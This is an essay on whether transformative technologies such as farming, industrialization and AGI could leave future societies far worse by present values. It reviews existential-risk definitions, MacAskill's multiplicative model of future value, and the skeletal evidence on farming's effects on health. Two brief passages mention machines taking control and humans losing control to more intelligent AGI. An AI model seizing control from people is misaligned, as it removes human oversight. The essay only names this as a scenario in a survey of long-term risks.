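# Whether transformative technological change could leave future societies far worse by current values

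## The question and where it comes from

A technological change is transformative when it is large enough to alter how most people live and work and who rules them. Human history has two clear cases. Farming began about 10,000 years ago in several parts of the world and took thousands of years to spread over most of the inhabited earth. Industrialization began in Britain in the late eighteenth century and reached most countries within about two hundred years. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have asked whether another change of this size could leave later societies far worse than today's by current values, even if humanity survives and nobody means any harm.

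A forager of 12,000 years ago, who lived by hunting and gathering, might well have said that the farming empires to come were not an improvement. Those empires had walled cities, temples, written poems and far more people than had ever been alive at once. They also had kings, tax collectors, slaves, long days in the fields, and measles, which needs large cities to keep spreading. A subject of one of those empires, who grew up with kings and grain, might find the forager's answer baffling. Nobody can check what people who lived through the change thought of it, because none of their memoirs survive, as Guive Assadi, a researcher on AI governance, concedes in *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The modern question is whether technological change could lead to a society that people alive today would likewise judge to be worse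 than their own.

### Growth, subsistence and existential risk

Farming and industrialization are both recent. *The Worst Mistake In The History Of The Human Race* (Diamond 1987) represents the human past as a single day, with each hour standing for 100,000 years. Farming starts at 11:54 p.m. On the same scale, industrialization starts about nine seconds before midnight, yet it has already rearranged world power. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi 2023) puts Britain's share of world output at about 1% before its industrial revolution and about 15% after it.

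On the standard account, better technology did little for the average person during most of the time between the two changes. The explanation comes from the political economist Thomas Malthus (1766–1834), and Nick Bostrom restates it in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). When workers' incomes rise, more of their children survive, and the larger workforce drives wages down again. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. If both grow by 1% a year, there are more families, but the typical family is no richer. A society is in a Malthusian condition when its population keeps growing until average income falls back to subsistence, the level at which people can just about feed themselves and replace their numbers. Over the last two centuries output has grown faster than population almost everywhere, and most people now live well above that level. But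 the Malthusian case shows that a technology can multiply what a society produces without making its people better off.

The debate also uses the concept of existential risk. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined this as the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines it similarly, as the risk of extinction or some other destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2020) adopts Ord's definition. Both definitions cover futures in which humanity survives.

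These definitions are hard to meet, though. Bostrom considers even a worldwide dark age endurable if it passes, and he dates the first man-made existential risk to the first explosion of an atomic bomb. By that standard the move to farming was not an existential catastrophe, whatever the forager thinks of it. The forager judges the future by the life and values of a foraging band, whereas the definitions compare it with what humanity could have achieved, so a future can do badly by one measure and well by the other.

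### Harm without a villain

In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi says that people discussing how the future could go badly mostly have one of three scenarios in mind. In the first, humanity dies out from a pandemic or an asteroid. In the second, people hold on to power and use it for bad ends, as a permanent dictatorship would. In the third, machines take control and pursue their own goals. The spread of farming fits none of these. If it was a change for the worse, it came about through many local decisions, most of them sensible.

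Diamond describes how that could happen. Foragers seldom lived more densely than one person per ten square miles, and mothers, who had to carry toddlers from camp to camp, spaced their children about four years apart. Farmers lived at roughly a hundred times that density, and a farming woman could have a child every two years. As populations slowly rose at the end of the ice ages, some bands began to grow food instead of limiting births. They outbred the bands that kept foraging, then killed them or drove them off the good land, since "a hundred malnourished farmers can still outfight one healthy hunter." Although this process was violent, the bands that planted the first crops were trying to feed their children and did not choose the kings and empires that followed.

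Dafoe, who works on the governance of AI, calls this kind of harm structural risk and distinguishes it from misuse and accident. Misuse requires someone who acts unethically, and an accident requires a developer who could, at least in principle, have foreseen or prevented the fault. In both cases, someone close to the harm could have averted it with better motives, more caution or more skill. His example of structural risk is the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. He finds it hard to fault any one person or group for these. The example fits blitzkrieg a little less well, since generals chose it, but it holds for sprawl and climate change, where millions of people bought cars for ordinary reasons.

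In practice the categories overlap. In a collective action problem, each party acts in its own interest and the group ends up worse off. Assadi points out that such problems also lie behind many extinction risks, since one of them keeps states from giving up their nuclear weapons. He therefore limits his concern to futures in which humanity avoids near-term extinction and uncontrolled competition continues. Dafoe adds that developers who race one another have a reason to cut corners on safety, so structural pressure can lead to an accident.

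### How the idea developed

Diamond's essay supplied the historical case. He rejected the belief that human history is a long story of progress, and argued that farming, on which cities and writing depend, made an elite better off and most people worse off. His evidence came largely from skeletons, and his conclusion is still disputed. Equitable Growth's reply, *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?*, accepts that farming brought more inequality and domination, questions whether foragers lived with less murder and kidnapping, and leaves open whether life got better or worse overall.

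Bostrom applied the worry to the future. *Existential Risks* includes among its catastrophes the "whimper", in which an advanced civilization arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value. In a 2004 paper, he criticized what he called the Panglossian view, named after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, that because biological and cultural evolution has led to good things so far, it will continue to do so. Bostrom replied that the past record may owe much to luck, and that even a reliable trend can end when conditions change. He argued for agnosticism about whether it would end, and sketched futures full of complex and productive activity in which nothing of value was left.

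The economist Robin Hanson added a reason to think that present conditions are the exception. *This is the Dream Time* (Hanson 2009) describes the modern era as a brief spell of wealth and rapid growth between forager ancestors and distant descendants who both live near subsistence. If income doubled only once a century, in a million years it would grow by a factor of 10^3000, but the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Income growth must therefore slow at some point, while groups that want many children can keep multiplying until they have used up the surplus. The limit on income growth is hard to dispute, but the return to subsistence depends on nobody restricting births over a very long time, and Hanson himself makes an exception for strong central controls. He does not regard the outcome as a disaster, and expects these descendants to be "basically happy". Fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime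 Drift*, Hanson judged that he had come close to his present worry about how cultures change but missed it, partly because he had given little thought to how painful a return to adaptive behavior might be.

Dafoe then generalized the point about racing developers. If competition can make people trade away safety for performance, it can make them trade away any other value that reduces performance, which he called value erosion. Assadi defined a broader possibility, the evolutionary future, as one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He also worked out what could prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a military advantage for defenders so large that a society could ignore its rivals. Against Diamond, he argued that farming was not really a mistake, because nobody could have chosen or refused it for humanity as a whole.

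The most recent contribution is a series of essays on "better futures" that Forethought, a research organization, published in August 2025. In *Introducing Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) argued that survival may be the smaller part of the problem, and illustrated this with figures close to his own views. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and a future in which it survives will be only 10% as good as the best feasible one, then the expected value of the future is 8% of the best feasible value. Removing all risk to survival would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would instead raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

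The result depends on the 10% figure. If a surviving future were already 90% as good as it could be, the same calculation would give 18% for survival and 8% for quality, so survival would come out ahead. MacAskill's standard is also more demanding than the forager's. He allows that a future could be wonderful compared with the present and still fall radically short of what was possible. The fear that the future will be worse than the present is a different concern.

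### The argument from large impacts

A simpler argument for concern requires no view about farming or competition. Richard Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) calls it the argument from large impacts. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people can. Even someone very unsure how AGI will turn out can expect it to affect the world a great deal, so research into how to direct its effects could prove very valuable. In the weak version, AGI will be at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution and will therefore alter the long-term future, which would make it the third such change after farming and industry. In the strong version, AGI will make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet, and since humans owe their control of the world to their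 intelligence, they should expect to lose that control unless they find a reliable way to keep it.

Ben Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, had already taken the weak version apart in a talk to an audience of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. He laid out three premises:

1. Effects that carry forward to future generations matter most.
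2. Technology is likely to make the future very different from the present.
3. AI stands out among the technologies likely to make especially large changes.

Garfinkel agreed with much of all three, but he did not think they showed that working on AI is a good way to influence the future. That requires leverage, meaning that something could go either way and that the outcome is likely to stay predictably good or bad far into the future. Long-term importance may be necessary for leverage, but it is not enough. He asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialization to turn out well for the world of today. It is not clear that this man could have done much. The same is true of people present at the early stages of the wheel, steel or electricity.

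Ngo accepted that the argument needs this extra premise and, in support of it, guessed that AI will develop faster than industry did, so fewer people will hold power during the transition and AI's long-term effects will be easier to influence. That is some reason for hope, though mainly for people close to those in power, and it also makes a bad choice by the few in power more dangerous. *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021), a reconstruction by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, states as a separate step that AI "currently looks tractable to influence". One objection it lists is that ease of influence matters as much as the size of the stakes, so one should estimate it rather than assume it. Another is that "size" depends on what one counts as a single development, since modern science as a whole is bigger than AI, and AI is bigger than any one algorithm.

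No step in that reconstruction states that the change will be for the worse. A shorter version, in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, tries to supply the missing step with the premise that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. That is plausible, but large impacts also raise the chance of large benefits. Farming and industrialization were both huge changes. Diamond thinks farming left most people worse off, while Bostrom, who is not an optimist on this subject, credits the past few hundred years with enormous improvements in life span, knowledge and political organization. We can't tell from the size of a change which of these it will resemble. Anyone who expects the next one to go badly has to explain what would make it do so and why later generations couldn't fix it.

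## What "far worse by current values" means

Current values are the things people alive now care about for their own sake. Most people want money for what it buys, so a future without money need not be a loss to them, but they value their friends for more than the favors those friends do. Two people can agree on every fact about a future society and still disagree about whether it would be far worse by current values, often because they differ on whose values to judge by, whether to take those values as they are or as they would be after reflection, and what to compare the society with.

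### Whose values

Judging the future by one person's values can give a clear answer that matters to nobody else. Someone who cares above all that people speak Latin can truthfully say that the world has been getting worse for more than a thousand years. The majority's values carry more weight, but they are hard to determine on questions that a transformed future would raise, such as whether it is good to bring new happy people into existence. MacAskill reported that, in a survey by Caviola and colleagues, people were as positive about adding a happy person as they were negative about adding an unhappy one. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* replies that this summary seems accurate for only one question in the survey, which would mean that the majority's view depends partly on how pollsters ask about it.

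One could also judge by values that many moral traditions share. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, the second essay in Forethought's series, set out what people with different moral views would find gravely wrong with the present world:

| Moral view | What its adherents find gravely wrong today |
|---|---|
| Most religious views | Most people follow the wrong faith or none, and spiritual values are eroding |
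| Conservative morality | Sex before marriage, gambling and drug use are common, while marriage and birth rates fall |
| Pro-life ethics | Over 70 million abortions a year, more than 100 times the number of homicides |
| Cosmopolitan ethics | Millions of children die each year of easily preventable diseases, and immigration laws keep people less free and the world poorer |
| Environmentalism | Climate change and the loss of ecosystems and species |
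| Communism and some kinds of socialism | Capitalism, extreme inequality and the alienation of workers |

Moorhouse and MacAskill call each of these a moral catastrophe, meaning a large loss of value compared with what society could have achieved. They do not claim that any of these groups thinks the world has become worse over time, or that extinction would be better. *No Easy Eutopia* adds in a note that many past societies would judge the modern world even more harshly, because they would be aghast at its loss of honor, loyalty and warrior virtues.

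The table shows wide agreement that the world is badly flawed but very little agreement about how. A worldwide religious revival would satisfy the believer but not the socialist. People agree more firmly on a shorter list of evils. In the collected series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suspects that any plausible ethics needs a way to say that a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion somewhat unhappy people. A warning about torture, famine or slavery will therefore persuade more people than a warning about the loss of piety or biodiversity. But it covers fewer futures, because a society could avoid all three evils and still lose most of what particular groups live for.

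### Before or after reflection

Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Most people still buy the meat. If a future society had ten times as many such farms, most shoppers would see little wrong with it by the values they act on now. But if they thought hard about the animals and changed their minds, as some people have, the same society would horrify them.

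History gives some reason to prefer the reflective standard. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and often even the victims did not see that these practices were wrong. A slaveholder who judged abolition by the values he already held would have called it a disaster.

MacAskill mostly uses the reflective standard. He often writes of the "correct" moral view, and invites readers who do not believe in objective moral facts to substitute the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. *On the limits of idealized values* calls the theory that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value "idealizing subjectivism", and argues that it has several problems. The reasoning is circular if a person already needs values to choose which idealized self to trust. It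 is indeterminate if several sensible ways of reflecting would lead the same person to different conclusions. The theory can also make people passive, because they may wait for an ideal self to supply the answer instead of deciding for themselves. The essay concludes that, without strong empirical assumptions, the theory is a poor source of an authoritative standard.

Pollsters can ask people about their current values, but nobody can observe what everyone would think after ideal reflection. Anyone who appeals to reflective values should therefore name the fact or argument they expect to change people's minds, such as the conditions inside chicken sheds.

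### Compared with what

The most familiar comparison is with today. Suppose that by 2150 machines do nearly all the work, and most people live on rations and have no vote. By the values of most people in today's democracies, that would be worse than the present. But many people already live on very little under governments they cannot remove, and for them the change might be slight.

One can also compare a future with what would have happened without the new technology. Suppose villagers with failing soil switch to a hardy new crop. Their grandchildren eat worse than they did, but most would have starved without the crop, so it helped even though life got worse. This comparison is necessary for judging whether a technology did harm, but it is also the hardest to make because it depends on events that never happened.

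MacAskill's calculations about survival use a different baseline, the best that people could have achieved. If a government finds a cure for malaria and lets only half the patients have it, the world is better than it was before, and better than if nobody had found the cure, but still much worse than it could easily have been.

Finally, a future can be worse than no future at all. Most people would prefer an empty galaxy to one where a civilization ran trillions of conscious computer programs in constant agony, with nothing good to offset it.

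These comparisons can give opposite verdicts on the same future. Suppose no future at all scores 0, a continuation of today's world scores 5, and the best achievable future scores 100. Suppose also that the world would have reached 12 without a certain new technology, but reaches 8 with it. People in that world are better off than people today, and the outcome is far better than extinction. But it falls a third short of what the world would have reached without the technology, and 92% short of the best achievable future.

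### The best feasible future and common-sense utopia

*No Easy Eutopia* mainly compares futures with the best achievable one. It defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, meaning the chance of a better one is only about 1 in 10,000. A near-best future, or eutopia (from the Greek for "good place"), has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

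Moorhouse and MacAskill define these percentages using gambles. They give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. Any other future has value *p* if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. A mostly-great future is therefore at least as good as a coin flip between a best feasible future and extinction. Someone can accept this scale and still refuse the gamble, for instance because they think it is wrong to risk other people's lives this way. The same method can measure how much worse a future would be than today's world. A future is half as good as today's world if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin flip between today's world continuing and extinction.

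The zero point also needs to be defined carefully. Commenting on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill, finm and Forethought, 2025), a summary of the essay, a reader named OscarD observed that extinction after a billion pleasant years is surely better than nothing, while a violent and painful extinction is worse. MacAskill conceded that the essay should at least have specified near-term extinction, and that only a very specific outcome would have a value of exactly zero.

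The essay's main thought experiment is a future called common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all "wonderfully happy" and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering anyone, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Most people would surely call this a great success. MacAskill and colleagues admit that it is strongly intuitive to prefer this world for certain over a 10% chance of a best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction. They conclude that the intuition is mistaken, because such a world could have serious hidden flaws.

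The treatment of digital beings is one way a future society could be far worse by current values. The description rules out most of their suffering, but people might still own them the way they own software today. Their lives might then be far poorer than they could have been, and owning a being with moral standing might be wrong even if the being enjoys its work. If digital beings had full rights instead, they could multiply quickly, become most of the electorate and run the society. Anyone who thinks that human values have special importance would see this as a catastrophe.

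The inhabitants might also have the wrong theory of wellbeing. According to hedonism, a life goes well if its experiences are good. Objective-list theories add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and preference theories hold that a life goes well when people get what they want. Today the choice of theory mostly doesn't affect how to help people, since money, health and education improve lives under all three. A civilization that could design new kinds of minds would have to choose between the theories. It could fill its cities with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call happiness machines, which feel bliss but do not grow or direct their own lives. A hedonist might consider this the best use of the available matter, while someone who holds an objective-list theory might see almost nothing of value in it.

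The right size of the population is just as uncertain. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. A critical-level view subtracts some positive level from each person's wellbeing before adding, so lives below that level reduce the total. For example, one population might have 1,000 people who each have a wellbeing of 10, and another 5,000 people who each have 3. On the total view, the smaller population is worth 10,000 and the larger one 15,000. With a critical level of 5, the smaller population is worth 5,000 and the larger one minus 10,000, which is worse than having no people at all.

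The people who live there may not mind any of this, and might even have engineered themselves to be content, though whether their approval would settle the matter is a separate question. There is also no safe design that every reasonable moral view would rate highly. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* that no society so far has come close to the best it could have been, with slavery in the past and factory farms in the present, so it would be surprising if a future one did so without trying. The historical record supports that argument, but it gives no reason to expect a society worse than today's, and by most people's current values, common-sense utopia would be a wonderful place.

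### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill explain how a single flaw could remove much of a future's value by treating that value as a product of largely independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If each factor is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best achievable, a future that scores 0.8 on each of five factors has a value of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33 of what was achievable, which is well short of mostly great. Each of the five would have to score about 0.87 for the value to reach 0.5, and about 0.98 for it to reach 0.9. A high value is harder to reach with more factors. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, gives the example of ten factors at 0.9 each, which multiply to 0.35.

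One very low score reduces the value of the future even more. *No Easy Eutopia* lists six scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021. The paper also considers random scores, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average score stays at 0.5 however many factors there are, but the expected value of the future halves with each new factor. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03, a future that beats three quarters of the others scores only 0.034, and one that beats 999 in every 1,000 scores about 0.48.

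These results depend on multiplying the factors. If the factors added up instead, the future with five scores of 0.8 would have 80% of the achievable value. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplying with the example of a person whose life is going well except for chronic pain, and whose wellbeing may be closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best lives. The example shows that one problem can spoil other goods, but it supports a milder version of the model. An ordinary life is usually worth a good deal, whereas a factor of 0.03 leaves at most 3% of the value.

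The results also depend on the factors being independent. If the five random scores rose and fell together, the expected value would be about 0.17, more than five times as high as before, even though no single factor had improved on average. Some correlation seems likely, since a society that is good at finding and correcting mistakes would probably do so in several areas at once. Carl Shulman, commenting on the summary by MacAskill and colleagues, objected to the practical conclusion. He argued that if value is a product of very many fragile factors, people who repair a few will still get many others wrong, and the future will remain a tiny fraction as good as the best possible one. Effort would then do more good in worlds where the factors are correlated because better knowledge and bargaining tend to help people get most things right. MacAskill replied that this holds for a hundred factors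 but perhaps not for five.

A more basic objection is that the model leaves out futures of negative value. Every factor lies between 0 and 1, so the worst possible product is close to 0, about as bad as extinction. Yet a civilization could be much worse than extinction if it spread suffering animals to other planets or kept vast numbers of digital beings in torment. Allowing negative factors would not fix the model, because two of them would multiply to a positive value. MacAskill acknowledges that futures worse than extinction matter and might even deserve top priority, but his series concentrates on making good futures better. That is reasonable for his purpose, but the model is less useful to someone who fears that technology will make the world far worse, because it cannot represent the worst cases.

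### The case for easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if many futures come close to the best by its standards, and fussy if very few do. Someone with an easygoing view might say that what matters is that people can live the lives they want, and that wealth and freedom are enough for that. An easygoing view also avoids a strange result of assuming that value grows in proportion to the resources people put to good use. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so on that assumption an ideal society that filled the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. A 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would then be far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will take that as a reason to reject the assumption.

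The obvious solution is to put a ceiling on value, so that after some point more good things add less and less, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most versions of this are fussy too. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilizations, humanity's share is so small that its value still grows almost in proportion to resources. To avoid this, the ceiling has to apply to the difference humanity makes.

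Even then, how two futures rank can depend on how one combines good things with bad ones. Suppose that *x* units of good are worth *x*/(1+*x*), which never exceeds 1, and that bad things count against a future by the same formula. Suppose also that one future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, while another has 5 units of good and no bad. If one values the good and bad separately and then subtracts, the mixed future scores 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the other scores 0.83. If one subtracts first, leaving 9 units of good, the mixed future scores 0.90 and ranks higher.

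If goods and bads are counted separately, a tiny share of bad uses can keep a future from being mostly great. Suppose common-sense utopia around a single star gets halfway to the ceiling on value. By symmetry, one star's worth of bad things gets halfway to the floor. A civilization spread over all the stars within reach would then fail to be mostly great if one part in 10²² of its resources went to bad ends. The same fraction of global wealth, taken as $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

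Subtracting first gives an easygoing view, but it has its own defect, an abrupt jump in value. A million galaxies of misery balanced by a million galaxies of joy would be no better than extinction, yet adding one happy solar system would make the whole mostly great. To avoid this jump, OscarD proposed multiplying people's average welfare by a function of their number that rises more and more slowly. MacAskill answered that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a view of this kind and that it has other problems. In particular, it would probably make near-term extinction look very attractive, since a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a good one. OscarD agreed that these were important weaknesses.

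Someone who cannot decide between these theories could average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill take three equally likely views on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 of the best feasible future. The average is about 0.53, just above the threshold for a mostly great future. But averaging this way treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view, which they think is a mistake. The methods they find more plausible give more weight to the 0.0001 view, although they decline to draw strong conclusions from this.

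The argument in *No Easy Eutopia* is strongest against people who want a precise theory that ranks every possible future, including galaxy-sized ones. The paper assumes that, for any two prospects, either one is better or the two are equally good, and it admits that this is "a very substantive assumption." Many people have no such ranking and do not feel the lack of one. By their current values, common-sense utopia is nearly as good as the future could be, and arguments about distant galaxies give them little reason to think otherwise unless they first accept that scale matters so much.

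Whether a technology will make the future far worse depends on which value is at stake, who holds it, and what the future is compared with. Hanson, for example, forecasts that our distant descendants will live near subsistence and be basically happy. People in rich countries now value comfort, and by that standard this future is far worse than their lives today. It may be no worse if they care only about happiness. Almost anyone would prefer it to extinction.

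## Whether farming made people's lives worse

Farming is the best historical test of whether a new technology can spread across the world and still leave people worse off, because archaeologists have skeletons from before and after its adoption. Its effects on health also raise few disputes about whose values to use, since people of almost every moral outlook would rather have healthy children than sick ones.

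Diamond argued that farming made most people hungrier, sicker and less free. Foragers ate a wide range of plants and animals, while early farmers lived mainly on one or a few starchy crops, which supplied calories but poor nutrition. A village that relied on one crop could starve if it failed. Parasites and infections spread more easily because people lived in crowded settlements that traded with each other. Grain could also be stored, so a ruler could seize it and live on it, whereas foragers who ate what they found each day had almost nothing to take.

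Diamond began with living foragers. One group of Bushmen in the Kalahari spent 12 to 19 hours a week getting food, and the Hadza of Tanzania spent 14 hours or less. The Bushmen ate about 75 kinds of wild plant, and in one study they averaged 2,140 kcal and 93 grams of protein a day, considerably more than the recommended allowance for people of their size. But the study took place in a month when food was plentiful, and the weekly hours exclude time spent preparing food. Diamond also conceded that foragers who have lived beside farmers for thousands of years are a poor guide to life before farming, so his case depends mostly on evidence from skeletons.

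### Bones and teeth

A child who is badly ill or hungry while the permanent teeth are forming may grow a band of thin enamel that stays visible for life. Small holes in the skull or the roofs of the eye sockets are another sign of poor health in childhood, and archaeologists have usually attributed them to anemia. Children also tend to become shorter adults when they are short of food or often sick, so adult height is evidence too.

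All of these signs appear at Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where archaeologists excavated about 800 skeletons from a people who took up intensive maize farming around AD 1150. Compared with the foragers before them, the farmers had nearly 50% more enamel defects, four times as much of the skull damage attributed to anemia, and three times as many bone lesions from infection. They also had more spinal wear, probably from hard labor. The anthropologist George Armelagos, who studied the site with colleagues, estimated that life expectancy at birth fell from about 26 years to 19. In Greece and Turkey, according to Diamond, men's average height fell from 5 feet 9 inches toward the end of the ice ages to 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BC.

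Surveys of many sites mostly find that health worsened with farming. Mark Cohen and Armelagos edited the first large one, *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984). Health declined in 19 of its 21 societies, according to a review quoted in Discover's *Grain disease and innovation*. Assadi cites later reviews by Clark Larsen (1995) and Patricia Lambert (2009) for his claim that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, a 2020 review, reports falling height in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia, the Middle East and the Americas.

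The same review also describes regions where height held steady or rose, including some where people took up wet-rice farming, which demands heavy labor but gives high yields. The surveys include only societies where archaeologists happened to find enough bones, so "19 out of 21" does not mean that farming harmed health in 90% of all early farming societies. But declines on several continents, with different crops, are hard to attribute to conditions in a single region.

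### The osteological paradox

In 1992 James Wood and colleagues raised a more serious objection in *The Osteological Paradox*. The dead in a cemetery are not a fair sample of the living. Illness also takes time to change bone, so someone whose skeleton has an old lesion must have survived the illness long enough for it to form.

Suppose a fever strikes 100 children in each of two villages. In the first, 80 die within days, before their bones change, and 20 recover with scarred bones. In the second, where the children are better fed, 20 die and 80 recover with scarred bones. An archaeologist would find scars on 20% of the skeletons from the first village and 80% of those from the second, and might conclude that the second village was less healthy. The farmers at Dickson Mounds could also have had more lesions because more of them survived illness.

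Population growth is a further problem because it lowers the average age at death in a cemetery. If half of all babies die at birth and everyone else dies at 50, life expectancy is 25. The average age at death is also 25 if the number of births stays constant. But if births grow by 1% a year, each year's newborns outnumber the people born 50 years earlier by 64%. The cemetery then holds more babies for each adult, and the average age at death falls to about 19, even though life expectancy is still 25.

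That is almost as large as the fall at Dickson Mounds, so the drop from 26 to 19 is weak evidence on its own. But only fast growth has such a large effect. A population growing by 1% a year doubles every 70 years. Some early farming populations may have grown that fast for a while, but not for thousands of years. At 0.1% a year, the average age at death in the example falls only to about 24.

Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers*, checked one of the skeletal signs in living people. They examined head scans of 375 adults aged about 40 or over from the Tsimane, who farm, hunt and fish in the Bolivian Amazon. About 12% had holes in the skull vault and 6% had them in the eye sockets. Those with eye-socket holes had weaker immune systems and a higher risk of tuberculosis, which supports reading these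 holes as a sign of poor health. However, neither kind of hole was associated with low hemoglobin, the usual measure of anemia. Childhood anemia might still have caused the holes and then cleared up over the decades. But the "fourfold increase in anemia" at Dickson Mounds is a fourfold increase in a kind of bone damage whose causes are uncertain.

Bones also leave out much of what people care about, such as whether a person was lonely or afraid. *Reconciling stress and health* (Reitsema and McIlvaine 2014) notes that the World Health Organization's definition of health includes mental and social well-being, which is hard to measure even in living people.

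### Height and ancestry

Comparisons of height are also hard to interpret, because Europe's population changed genetically as well as in diet. Farmers from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, brought farming to Europe between about 10,000 and 7,000 years ago and mixed with the foragers they met. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* (2026) estimates that about 80% of the mixed population's ancestry came from the farmers. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* (2017) found that the foragers had been genetically tall, and genetic height fell sharply with the arrival of farming. So Europe's farmers would probably have been shorter than its foragers even on the same diet.

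In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (2022), Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues tried to separate the effects of genes on height from those of living conditions. They studied 167 prehistoric European adults for whom they had both DNA and a height estimate from the long bones. For each person, they calculated a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on height, as measured in modern Europeans. They then compared the person's estimated height with the height expected from the score.

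Compared with earlier foragers, people of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were 3.82 cm shorter than expected from their genetic scores for height. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. But only 23 of the 167 people studied lived before the Neolithic, and the score accounted for only about 8% of the variation in height, so it could easily have missed other inherited differences. When Marciniak and colleagues added broader measures of ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm, and the probability of getting a gap that large by chance rose to 12%.

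This is moderate evidence that Europe's first farmers grew up in worse conditions than its foragers. It also suggests a much smaller effect than the six-inch (15 cm) drop in height that Diamond reports for Greek and Turkish men, although his figures come from a different region and were not corrected for ancestry.

Wood's argument applies to height too, since foragers might look tall because their stunted children died young. But heights in this sample have a standard deviation of about 7 cm. To raise the survivors' average by nearly 4 cm, roughly the shortest third of the children would have had to die and all the others survive, which is far more selective than any real famine or disease.

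### Disease and early death

Ancient DNA gives more direct evidence about infections. In *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025) searched the remains of 1,313 people, spanning 37,000 years, for traces of bacteria, viruses and parasites. The earliest traces they found of diseases that pass from animals to people date from about 6,500 years ago, and detections peaked around 5,000 years ago. The earliest cases of plague date from about 5,700 to 5,300 years ago.

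These results support Diamond's claim that farming brought new diseases, but the first of these infections appears more than 5,000 years after farming began in the Near East. They are therefore a poor explanation for stunted growth among the first farmers. Sikora and colleagues link the rise in infections to the widespread keeping of livestock, and the later peak to herders who migrated from the Eurasian steppe. However, their method works best for infections that reach high levels in the blood, and it would usually miss tuberculosis. Their data also contain nothing on RNA viruses, the group that includes measles and influenza.

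Foragers also had infectious diseases. One who lived in Russia about 11,000 years ago carried the bacterium that causes diphtheria and another that infects the stomach, and foragers in Siberia had hepatitis B. Many also died young. *The evolution of health inequalities in the western world* (2026) gives a life expectancy of 20 to 40 years for early forager communities, where childbirth, childhood and epidemics may have accounted for up to two thirds of deaths. According to Sikora and colleagues, until around 1850 at least a quarter of all children died before their first birthday, and about another quarter died before they turned 15. Farming may have made child deaths more common in some places, but they were already common before it began.

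### Food per hour of work

The economist Samuel Bowles pointed out in New Scientist (2011) that early farmers might have had an easier living even though they were sickly, since crowding can make people ill even when food is plentiful. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* (2011), he estimated how many calories early farming and foraging each produced per hour of work. He used records of recent foragers and of farmers with hand tools, along with archaeological data.

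The answer depends heavily on which hours one counts. Suppose a family works 1,000 hours in its fields and harvests 1,000 kg of grain, of which 65% is edible, at 3,500 kcal per kg. That comes to 2,275 kcal per hour of fieldwork. But the family also spends 900 hours husking and grinding the grain. If a fifth of the harvest goes to seed, rats and rot, the family also needs 1,250 hours of fieldwork to have 1,000 kg left for food. Dividing the same calories by all 2,150 hours gives about 1,060 kcal per hour, less than half the first figure.

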